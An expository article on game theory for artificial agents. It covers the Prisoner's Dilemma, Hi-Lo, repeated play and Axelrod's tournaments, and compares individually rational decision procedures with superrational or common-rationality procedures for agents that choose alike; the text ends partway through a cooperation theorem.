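# Individual Rationality and Cooperative Decision Procedures in Artificial Agents

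## Games, preferences and decision procedures

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When several agents interact, what each achieves depends partly on what the others choose. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for describing them. People who share that vocabulary still disagree about which decision procedure, or rule for choosing actions, designers should build into an agent.

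Shared resources are the clearest case. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel for patient data. The devices cannot continually consult a central coordinator, so at every step each one decides alone whether to try for the channel or hold back, without information about the channel's capacity or the number of competing devices. If too many try at once, critical alerts arrive late or not at all.

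In a two-agent version of this problem, two software agents share one network link, and each has a file to send. When the link gets crowded, each agent can slow down or keep sending at full speed. If both slow down, both files arrive in reasonable time. If only one does, its file hardly moves while the other goes through at once. If neither does, the link clogs and both do badly, though not as badly as an agent that slows down alone.

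### Utility and the payoff matrix

Game theorists reason about the two agents by replacing these descriptions with numbers. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how highly the agent ranks it. For a program, a "preference" need be no more than this ranking. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability, so an even chance of 5 or 0 counts as 2.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

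An agent's utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by ten, or adding seven to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. A utility of 3 for one agent therefore need not be the same benefit as a utility of 3 for another, and anyone who adds them has to say how the two scales compare.

Call slowing down "cooperate" and sending at full speed "defect". A payoff matrix then lists every combination of moves, with agent 1's utility before agent 2's:

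| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The basic dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, which from best to worst are for defecting on a cooperator, joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents also cannot improve on joint cooperation by taking turns or tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom, because either would give each agent an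 average of 2.5 instead of 3.

### Dominance, equilibrium and Pareto optimality

One move dominates another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating because it yields a payoff of 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An agent can work this out without a theory of its opponent or even knowledge of the opponent's payoffs.

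In a weaker relation, one move never does worse than another and sometimes does better. The scoring rule in Johnson's experiments produces this relation when the game is reduced to two devices and one free slot. A device that tries for the slot scores +1 if the other holds back and −1 if the other also tries. A device that holds back scores −1 either way. Trying can therefore raise a device's score but never lower it, yet if both devices follow this reasoning, both score −1.

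Most games have no dominant move, and there the agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Write $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s utility when it makes move $a_i$ and the others make moves $a_{-i}$. Then $a_i^*$ is a best response to $a_{-i}$ if

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every move } a_i \text{ open to } i.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and moves has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise.

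An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be good for the agents. The usual minimal test of whether an outcome is good for them is Pareto optimality, which an outcome satisfies if no agent can do better without another doing worse. The test doesn't compare one agent's utility with another's, so it avoids the problem of scales. It is also a weak test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three of the four outcomes pass, including both in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. The only outcome that fails is joint defection, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

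Flood and Dresher seem to have taken this as a counterexample to the idea that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, was not persuaded. He pointed out that the fact that their players had not defected in all hundred rounds did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

The other game that matters here contains no conflict of interest at all. Two agents have to exchange data and must tune to the same channel without consulting each other. Both know that one channel carries twice as much as the other. This is Hi-Lo:

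| | Agent 2 picks High | Agent 2 picks Low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 picks High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 picks Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The definitions above do not easily yield High, even though it looks like the obvious answer. Neither move dominates the other. High-High and Low-Low are both Nash equilibria, the latter because an agent that switches from Low to High on its own drops from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks High with probability 1/3. Against such an opponent, High and Low have the same expected payoff of 2/3 (2 × 1/3 and 1 × 2/3), which is worse than either match. High is the better reply exactly when the other agent picks High with a probability above 1/3. So an agent that seeks a best response first needs a belief about what the other will do, and the other agent is in the same position.

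### Decision procedures

A decision procedure is a rule for choosing a move in every game an agent may face. Formally, it is a function $P$ that takes a game $g$ and a position $i$ in that game and returns a move $P(g, i)$ from the set $A_i(g)$ of moves available in that position. If the procedure randomises, it returns a probability for each move. The description of $g$ includes what the agent knows about its opponents. "Make the dominant move if there is one, and otherwise pick at random" is a procedure, whereas "defect in this game" is a move. This procedure does poorly in Hi-Lo, where two agents that follow it fail to match half the time.

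One practical reason to judge the procedure, rather than the moves that earn payoffs, is that a programmer writes a rule that picks moves in games she has never seen. A bad rule can do well in any one of those games by luck. Other agents may also learn or read the rule and adjust their behaviour to it before anyone moves.

Another reason is that many copies of one program may run at once and meet each other. If two agents run the same procedure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it neither randomises nor treats the two positions differently, both make the same move. They get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, and the outcomes with 5 and 0 cannot occur. Cooperating therefore does better in a comparison of procedures that assumes both agents will run the chosen one, but defecting does better in a comparison of moves that holds the other agent's move fixed. Both calculations are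 correct, and much of the disagreement about how artificial agents should choose is about which one an agent should act on.

A drawback of judging procedures is that their ranking depends on which other procedures they play against. A procedure that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets a payoff of 3 per game against others like it and 0 against defectors. Whether it is a good procedure therefore depends on which games it will face, how often, and against whom.

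### Acting on one's own preferences, and being selfish

Game theorists usually describe their agents as self-interested, which is a misleading term. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2008) uses it to mean that each agent has its own ranking of the ways the world could go and acts on that ranking. An agent may rank outcomes that are good for others highly, so the term does not imply that agents care only about themselves or wish each other harm.

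The utilities in a game matrix are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. In the example of the two agents on the network link, an agent that cared enough about the other's file would have different utilities. Someone who objects that a kind agent would cooperate is therefore, strictly speaking, describing a different game.

Unselfish aims do not remove the dilemma either. Suppose one agent sends records for a children's hospital and the other for a flood-relief agency. Neither principal wants anything for itself, but each ranks outcomes by how soon its own records arrive. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting still dominates, and if both agents defect, they get 1 each. The Encyclopedia's entry states the general point that the members of a group may all succeed less by pursuing their goals individually, whatever those goals are. An agent that works for a principal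 is designed to pursue goals in this way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that assistants built on large language models can produce poor collective results even when they are competent and act rationally for their principals.

The phrase "individually rational" causes a separate confusion, because it has two established uses. It can describe a way of choosing: the agent does what is best by its own preferences and treats the other agents' choices as independent of its own. That is what "individual rationality" means from here on. Economists also apply the phrase to outcomes. An outcome is individually rational in their sense if it gives each agent at least its security level, the payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

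$$v_i = \max_{s_i} \, \min_{a_{-i}} \, u_i(s_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $s_i$ may be a randomised choice and $u_i$ then stands for expected utility. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 1, since an agent that defects gets at least that much and an agent that cooperates may get 0. Joint cooperation pays 3 and so is individually rational as an outcome, even though neither agent reaches it by choosing in the individually rational way. In Hi-Lo no fixed move guarantees anything, but an agent that picks High with probability 1/3 can expect 2/3 whatever the other does. By that standard Low-Low, at 1 each, is acceptable too.

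### Benevolent and selfish agents in the 1980s

AI researchers were slow to take up these questions, mainly because they had assumed that agents would help one another. The field of distributed AI studied how several programs could work on a problem together. In one common method, the contract net, an agent with a task it could not do announced the task to the network, collected bids from other agents, and awarded the work to the most suitable bidder. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a survey of the field, pointed out that such schemes assumed any idle agent able to do a task would accept it. Agents also shared partial results without requiring anything in return.

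At Stanford, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" in *Deals Among Rational Agents* and argued that it would not hold in the real world. They imagined an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary while representing its own owner's wishes, and autonomous vehicles from two allied armies that meet in the field with different goals. The agents' interests in such cases are neither identical nor wholly opposed, and methods that assumed benevolence could not handle these cases. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein later described this as the first work in AI to use game theory to analyse interactions between agents.

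Game theory assumed that each player pursues its own payoff and can count on the others to be rational too. Rosenschein and Genesereth borrowed the payoff matrix but allowed an agent's assumptions about the others to vary. An agent might allow for any move by the others, even a random one. It might instead assume that they choose rationally, that their moves don't depend on its own, or both. Agents could also make binding promises. Each agent submitted the set of outcomes it would accept, and an outcome that appeared in every set became the deal. If there were several, a fair arbiter chose among them. The same formalism covered agents with identical goals and agents with different ones.

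The Stanford group also studied agents that cannot communicate. The abstract of *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986) describes the advantages of extending rationality "from individual actions to decision procedures", the same shift discussed above.

Durfee reports that researchers in distributed AI disagreed about whether to abandon the assumption that agents are benevolent. Critics called shared goals contrived and argued that cooperation between autonomous agents must arise from selfishness. Others replied that the agents are artificial, so people can build them with common goals. This reply works well when a single designer builds every agent, but it helps little in Johnson's hospital ward, where the devices come from different manufacturers. Even within one organisation, agents with a common goal can disagree. In Durfee's example, a car company's marketing, design and manufacturing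 specialists all want a profitable, well-made car but disagree about how to get one. His survey also describes the "purely selfish, utility-maximizing" agent as if the two terms were equivalent, but a benevolent agent can maximise utility too.

Other agents can enter a decision procedure in several ways, and a designer may combine them:

- The agent forecasts what the others will do and gives a best response to that forecast.
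- The agent's preferences give weight to how well the others do.
- The agent assumes that agents similar to it will reach the same choice.
- The agent has a disposition to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate.
- The agent asks what the group should do and then does its own part.
- The agent reads the other agent's program and lets its move depend on what it finds there.

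## The case for each agent doing what is best for itself

Holders of this view treat other agents as part of an agent's circumstances. The agent forecasts what the others will do and makes the move with the highest expected utility. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the same principle applies to choices that involve no other agents, so games don't need a separate decision theory.

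The economist Ken Binmore has defended this view for decades. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that his mother used to scold him by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He would silently reply that he wasn't everybody. It would be bad if everyone misbehaved, but his own misbehaviour wouldn't cause that. Binmore thinks Immanuel Kant made his mother's mistake when he told people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws.

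### Case analysis

*Cooperation Without Communication*, by Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein at Stanford, states the boy's reply as a theorem called case analysis. The theorem uses terms defined by Rosenschein and Genesereth. Let $X_i(m)$ be the set of moves by the others that agent $i$ considers possible if it makes move $m$. A move $d$ is irrational if there is another move $c$ such that every payoff the agent might get from $d$ is lower than every payoff it might get from $c$.

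**Theorem.** Suppose $c$ dominates $d$, so that $u_i(d, x) < u_i(c, x)$ for every combination $x$ of the others' moves. If the others' procedures do not depend on agent $i$'s procedure, then $d$ is irrational.

**Proof.** The others' procedures return some combination of moves $x^*$, which agent $i$ may not know. By independence, those procedures do not depend on agent $i$'s own, so $x^*$ is the same whether it makes $c$ or $d$, and $X_i(c) = X_i(d) = \{x^*\}$. The only possible payoffs are therefore $u_i(d, x^*)$ from $d$ and $u_i(c, x^*)$ from $c$. By dominance, $u_i(d, x^*) < u_i(c, x^*)$, so $d$ is irrational.

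Without independence, the conclusion doesn't follow. If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no idea how the other's move relates to its own, cooperating might bring 0 or 3 and defecting might bring 1 or 5. Cooperating could then bring more than defecting (3 rather than 1), so the definition doesn't rule it out. If the agent is sure the other will make the same move, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1, and the definition rules out defecting.

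The same assumption is easy to miss when the agent works with probabilities. If the other agent cooperates with probability $q$, defecting has an expected payoff of $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ and cooperating has $3q$, so defecting is better by $1 + q$ for any $q$. But this calculation assumes that $q$ is the same whichever move the agent makes. The usual defence is that agents who choose separately and at the same time can't influence each other. This defence works under causal decision theory, where only the effects of a move count, but may not work under evidential decision theory, where what a move is a sign of also counts.

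An agent can take the reasoning further if it knows the other's payoffs. The Stanford researchers used this game:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 picks A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

Agent 1 does better with A whatever agent 2 picks. Agent 2 has no dominant move, because B is its better reply to A and A is its better reply to B. But if agent 2 knows that agent 1 is rational and treats the two choices as independent, it can use iterated case analysis. It first rules out B for agent 1. Against A, its own move A gives it 1 and B gives it 2, so it picks B, and both agents get 2.

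Both agents would have done better if agent 1 had picked B and agent 2 had picked A, which would have given them 3 and 5 respectively. So the dilemma can arise even when only one agent has a dominant move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such games "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemmas, because one player must know the other's payoffs and that the other is rational.

### What the payoffs already include

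Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, answers the common objection that a decent agent would cooperate anyway by explaining where the numbers in the payoff matrix come from. He starts from revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Suppose the two players are Adam and Eve. To write down Adam's payoffs, an economist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If Adam would defect, defecting gets the larger number in that column. The economist then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had defected, and fills in the other column the same way.

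If Adam would defect both when he knows Eve will cooperate and when he knows she will defect, he has the preferences of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and those preferences already reflect any concern he has for Eve. So a player who cooperates in a true Prisoner's Dilemma contradicts his own preferences. Binmore grants that this conclusion is a tautology, but points out that 2 + 2 = 4 is also a tautology and nobody dismisses it for that reason.

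Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that players should defect and that all their motives belong in the payoffs, but denies that choices can define those payoffs. In the actual game, Adam picks a move without knowing Eve's, whereas Binmore's questions suppose that Eve has already moved and Adam alone decides the outcome. If such hypothetical choices are allowed, one could also ask Adam to choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, and he would choose joint cooperation.

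Binmore is right that nobody may add kindness to the analysis after fixing the payoffs. But his two questions don't show that Adam should defect when he doesn't know Eve's move. That conclusion requires Eve's move to stay the same whichever move Adam makes, which is again the independence step in case analysis. A program might defect against any opponent whose move it knows, but cooperate with a copy of itself whose move it doesn't yet know. This contradicts the program's preferences only if the copy's move is independent of its own.

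### Cooperation in repeated play

Binmore sees no paradox in joint defection. He compares rational players in a single Prisoner's Dilemma to strong swimmers who drown when thrown into a lake with their feet in concrete. The players defect because the game lacks the conditions for rational cooperation, mainly the prospect of playing again.

Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the same two agents will play another. Agent 2 follows a strategy called Grim: it cooperates until agent 1 defects, and from then on it always defects. If agent 1 always cooperates, it can expect a total of

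$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

If it defects now, it gets 5 in this round and at most 1 in every later one, for a total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 3 \ge 5 - 4\delta, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At exactly 1/2, the agents can expect only two rounds in total, and both plans are worth 6. Agent 1 can't gain by defecting later instead, because it faces the same choice in every round it reaches. If both agents follow Grim, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. The threat is also credible, since defecting is the best reply to an agent that will always defect.

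This doesn't conflict with case analysis, because in a repeated game the agent chooses a strategy for all rounds, and no strategy is dominant. Always defecting is the best reply to an agent that always cooperates, but against Grim it does worse than cooperating if $\delta$ is above 1/2. The two agents can choose their strategies independently even though those strategies make later moves depend on earlier ones. Binmore credits David Hume with the idea and quotes his remark that "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness".

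In the early 1950s several game theorists independently found a much more general result, the folk theorem. If the game is likely enough to continue, a pattern of play is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game whenever it gives each agent a higher average payoff than the lowest level to which the others can hold that agent. The proof uses the same kind of threat as Grim. Agents follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the others hold that agent to its lowest level from then on. In a two-player game this level is the agent's security level, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

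The theorem allows many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Suppose agent 1 always cooperates while agent 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Their averages are 1.5 and 4. A patient agent 1 will accept this if the alternative is permanent joint defection, which would give it an average of only 1. Joint defection in every round is also an equilibrium. Self-interest can therefore sustain cooperation, but it can sustain these other outcomes too. Binmore thinks human norms of fairness evolved to select among such equilibria, much as a convention settles which side of the road to drive on.

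The agents also have to be able to watch each other. Binmore's example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without written contracts because a trader suspected of cheating loses access to the market. A software agent that could come back under a new name would lose less by being excluded.

Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says he thinks they bring habits from daily life, where people interact repeatedly. When an anthropologist ran a game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma of East Africa, her assistants recognised it as the *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools, in which the village enforces contributions. Binmore reports that when people in Western experiments play such games repeatedly with new partners,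 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. He takes this as evidence against economists who explain the early cooperation by a strong concern for others. However, people who cooperate only with cooperators would also stop after meeting enough defectors.

Cooperation can break down if the agents know which round is the last. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds for it to affect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to round one. They each end up with 10 instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating.

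Besides a known final round, this argument requires each agent to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on, even after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. A small doubt about the other's rationality can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, people in long games behave much the same whether or not they know the length, except in the last few rounds. Programs could come closer than people to the theory's assumptions, because designers can fix an agent's reasoning and publish it.

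### Axelrod's tournaments

The folk theorem doesn't specify which strategy an agent should use against unknown opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this question by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and published his results in the early 1980s. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, where the entrants all knew the results of the first.

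Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects first and answers each defection with only one of its own. It won on total score by cooperating with many different programs. According to Axelrod, it succeeded because it never defects first, punishes defection, forgives, and is easy to understand. In the first tournament, the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

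Tit for Tat punishes defection more mildly than Grim, so it needs a longer future to deter it. An opponent can defect in one round, cooperate in the next for a payoff of 0 while Tit for Tat retaliates, and then repeat the cycle. Each cycle brings 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so Tit for Tat deters this only if $5 \le 3 + 3\delta$, or $\delta \ge 2/3$.

Later work has removed most of Tit for Tat's special status. Binmore's review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* describes simulations in which successful programs multiply from one generation to the next. In a rerun of Axelrod's own simulation, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When the economist Bruce Linster systematically varied the starting mix, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. When the simulation started with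 all 26 of the simplest programs, those with at most two internal states, Grim usually ended up with more than half the population, although it never forgives. In much longer simulations with mutation, programs that begin by trying to exploit their opponents prevailed.

Axelrod also ran his evolutionary simulation with a fixed number of rounds. The unravelling argument implies that if every possible strategy had been present, the survivors would never have cooperated. The results held up because none of the 63 programs exploited the ending. According to the Encyclopedia's entry, Tit for Tat finished fourteenth out of fifty in a 2000s tournament that closely followed Axelrod's design.

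Mistakes are also a problem, because one accidental defection between two copies of Tit for Tat sets off a long series of retaliations. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and occasional mistakes, their average payoff falls towards 2.25 over a long game, the same as for two agents that move at random. One remedy is to leave some defections unpunished, and a formula that the Encyclopedia's entry takes from Molander (1985) gives the right share for these payoffs as one in three. Binmore keeps only retaliation from Axelrod's four properties, and he adds that in larger groups someone other than the victim can punish.

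### Rules of encounter and binding deals

If self-interested agents do badly in one game, designers can change the game. Manufacturers whose agents will meet can agree on the rules of encounter, the protocol for interactions between those agents. They assume that each agent will pursue its own goals and look for rules that lead to good results when it does. Ideally, the outcome is Pareto optimal, no agent can gain by departing from the intended strategy, and the protocol requires little computation.

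A telephone could ask three carriers for bids whenever its owner makes a long-distance call. Suppose the carriers can profitably carry the call for as little as 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the cheapest carrier has a reason to ask for more than 18. It might guess that the others will bid at least 22, ask for 21, and lose the call to the carrier that bids 20. Carriers would also spend money on predicting each other's bids.

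Now suppose that the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Let a carrier's true minimum be $c$ and the lowest rival bid be $b$. If $c < b$, the carrier earns $b - c$ with any winning bid, so raising its bid can only lose it the call. If $c > b$, it could win only by bidding below $b$, and would then receive less than its minimum. Bidding $c$ therefore never does worse than another bid and sometimes does better. The cheapest carrier gets the call and no carrier gains from studying its competitors, but the caller pays 20 cents instead of 18.

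Here the designer uses dominant strategies to produce a good outcome, so the carriers don't need goodwill or the ability to predict each other's behavior. Repeating the auction can undo this, because carriers that meet in thousands of auctions a day could keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them, as the folk theorem allows.

Binmore defends the assumption of self-interest as a precaution. People who design institutions should expect that rogues will eventually find any loophole and that others will learn from them. Tax authorities audit returns on this assumption, and he thinks public revenue would obviously fall if they stopped. This argument is strong for someone writing a protocol that strangers' software will use, but weaker for someone deciding how to build their own agent.

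Binding deals are another way to change the game. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's scheme, a mechanism enforces a deal that all the agents have offered to accept. Without such a deal, they make their separate moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent offers the outcome in which it exploits the other, since making that offer can't hurt it. But each knows that a rational opponent won't accept being exploited. If an agent also offers joint cooperation, its payoff is 3 instead of 1 if the other does the same, and is unchanged otherwise. Both agents therefore offer joint cooperation, and it becomes the deal.

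Each agent still treats the other's offer as fixed, so the two cooperate without giving up independence. The scheme also works in Hi-Lo, where both agents can offer High-High.

The deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma works because it is enforced. Binmore uses a game called the Stag Hunt to show how little talk alone may achieve. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium, but Adam wants Eve to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself, since this raises his payoff from 0 to 4 if he cooperates and from 2 to 3 if he defects. Eve therefore learns nothing from his assurances. Agents that want binding deals need an outside authority, or code that carries out the agreement automatically.

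### What the view costs

Two agents that meet once, with no enforcement and no common designer of the rules, get 1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they could have had 3.

In Hi-Lo the procedure gives no definite answer, because case analysis rules out neither choice and the agent has no basis for a belief about what the other will choose. Experience can provide that basis, but it gives an agent as good a reason to pick Low in a population that has settled on Low as to pick High in one that has settled on High. Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that game theorists had covered this gap by appealing to common sense and assuming that players would choose the better equilibrium. Team reasoning, in which agents ask what the group should do, is one attempt to fill the gap.

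In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known charge against what he called the Self-interest Theory, a close relative of this view. According to the theory, as Mintoff quotes it in *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010), each person has most reason to do "whatever would be best for himself". Doing what is best for oneself is narrower than acting on one's own preferences, but Parfit's charge applies to both because it requires only that different agents have different aims.

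A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when they all successfully follow it than when none of them do. The Self-interest Theory is self-defeating in this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory, because it is about what each person has reason to do, and each person in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better by following it, whatever the other does. Everyone would do better if everyone departed from it, but the theory is not a code for groups. Adams (1989) reports in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that Parfit thought common-sense morality, by contrast, "fails in its own terms" when it is self-defeating.

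Budolfson (2024) argues in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* that every interesting theory of what people ought to do, including moral theories, is sometimes collectively self-defeating. If so, collective self-defeat can't by itself be a reason to prefer a rival theory to self-interest.

Parfit did think the theory could be indirectly self-defeating for an individual. Someone disposed never to act against his own interest may do worse than someone with a different disposition, for example because nobody trusts his promises. David Gauthier built a rival account of rationality on this possibility.

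Parfit's defence works for an agent that controls only its own move. It is less useful to a company that installs the same decision procedure in a million assistants that mostly deal with one another, because the company then chooses for both players in most of their games.

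## The case for choosing as if similar agents choose alike

Two copies of an AI assistant facing the same position will make the same move, as long as the program doesn't randomise. Two reasoners who have never met may also be able to expect each other to choose alike, because good reasoning tends to lead different people to the same answer. The best-known argument for this comes from the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his columns for *Scientific American*.

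### Superrationality

In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect. He would use it as that person's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars from Scientific American. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57. If everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. He told them not to consult anyone and to aim only to maximize their own winnings.

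Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Most of the defectors he quotes gave some form of case analysis. Sidney Nagel reasoned that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Robert Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that Tit for Tat won, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

Scott Buresh came closer to the answer Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that the others would think as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defecting against that many cooperators would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. But his calculation treated the number of cooperators as fixed, so it would have favored defecting whatever that number was.

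Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and he thought that even those who did had the wrong reasons. Daniel Dennett compared defecting to selling someone the Brooklyn Bridge and said he would rather be the buyer. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin.

The argument he had hoped for starts from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then rational players in the same position will also reach the same answer, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers the $57 they get if all cooperate to the $19 they get if all defect, so each should cooperate.

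Hofstadter thought this holds even if the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes. Suppose a child has written 49, then checks her division and changes her answer to 39. The answers in the other children's envelopes don't change, but she now expects them to be 39. Likewise, a player who becomes convinced that logic requires defection should expect to find D in the envelopes.

The players also have to rely on one another to see all this. Hofstadter called reasoners superrational if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on this, and so on. In his letter he said that everyone was very bright, but he didn't stress that everyone would be using reason alone, and he later wished he had.

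A defender of defection can accept the point about the schoolchildren and still hold that all rational players will choose D. The argument for cooperation also needs the player to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting as if she could bring about either. Whether she may treat her choice as linked to the others' in this way is a separate dispute.

If she may, the method gives definite answers, including to the question of whether to randomise. Suppose both players in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with the same probability $p$. Each can then expect

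$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2,$$

which rises all the way to $p = 1$, so they should cooperate for certain. This depends on the size of the temptation. If a player could get 10 by defecting on a cooperator, the expected payoff would be $1 + 8p - 6p^2$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time and average about 3.67, which is more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

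### What an agent assumes about the others

Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein developed a version of this idea for programs in a 1984 Stanford report, which they published two years later as *Cooperation Without Communication*. They treated the link between agents' choices as one of several assumptions an agent could make. Recall that $X_i(m)$ is the set of moves by the others that agent $i$ considers possible if it makes move $m$. The Stanford researchers' assumptions amount to different restrictions on this set:

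| Assumption | What agent $i$ takes for granted | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal rationality | Nothing. The others may make any move, even a random one. | Neither move is ruled out |
| Separate rationality | $X_i(m)$ contains only moves that are rational for the others. | Neither move is ruled out |
| Unique rationality | $X_i(m)$ contains one combination of moves, the same for every $m$. | Defect |
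| Common rationality | The others use the same procedure as agent $i$. | Cooperate |

Separate rationality alone achieves nothing here, because it doesn't specify which moves are rational. Common rationality replaces unique rationality, the independence assumption behind case analysis. Under common rationality, an agent considering a switch from procedure $P$ to procedure $Q$ must suppose that the others switch too, so their moves may change along with its own.

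Matthew Ginsberg gave a puzzle in *Decision Procedures* (1985) to show that independence can fail. An alien offers you a choice of two envelopes, one containing some number of dollars and the other the same number of cents. The alien is omniscient and filled the envelopes knowing which one you would take. It put in one dollar and one cent if you were going to take the dollars, and a thousand of each if you were going to take the cents.

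| | One unit in each envelope | A thousand units in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take the dollars | $1 | $1,000 |
| You take the cents | $0.01 | $10 |

Taking the dollars pays a hundred times as much in either column, so it is the better choice by case analysis. But people who take the dollars get $1, and people who take the cents get $10. Nobody gets $1,000 or $0.01. Your choice has no effect on the envelopes, which are already full, but their contents still depend on it.

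The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes with money. Martin Gardner mentioned Newcomb's problem when he sent Hofstadter his answer of D. A program that plays against a copy of itself is in nearly the same position as the player in Newcomb's problem, because it can infer the copy's choice from its own.

### The cooperation theorem

Let $P(g)$ be the joint move that results in game $g$ when every agent uses procedure $P$. Under common rationality, an agent compares procedures by how well it would do if every agent used each one. It rejects $P$ if some other procedure $Q$ would do at least as well for it in every position of every game, and better in at least one.

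**Cooperation theorem.** Suppose that in game $g$ the joint move $s$ is worse than the joint move $r$ for some players and better for none:

$$u_i(s) \le u_i(r) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_k(s) < u_k(r) \text{ for some } k.$$

Then agents with common rationality never choose $s$ in $g$.

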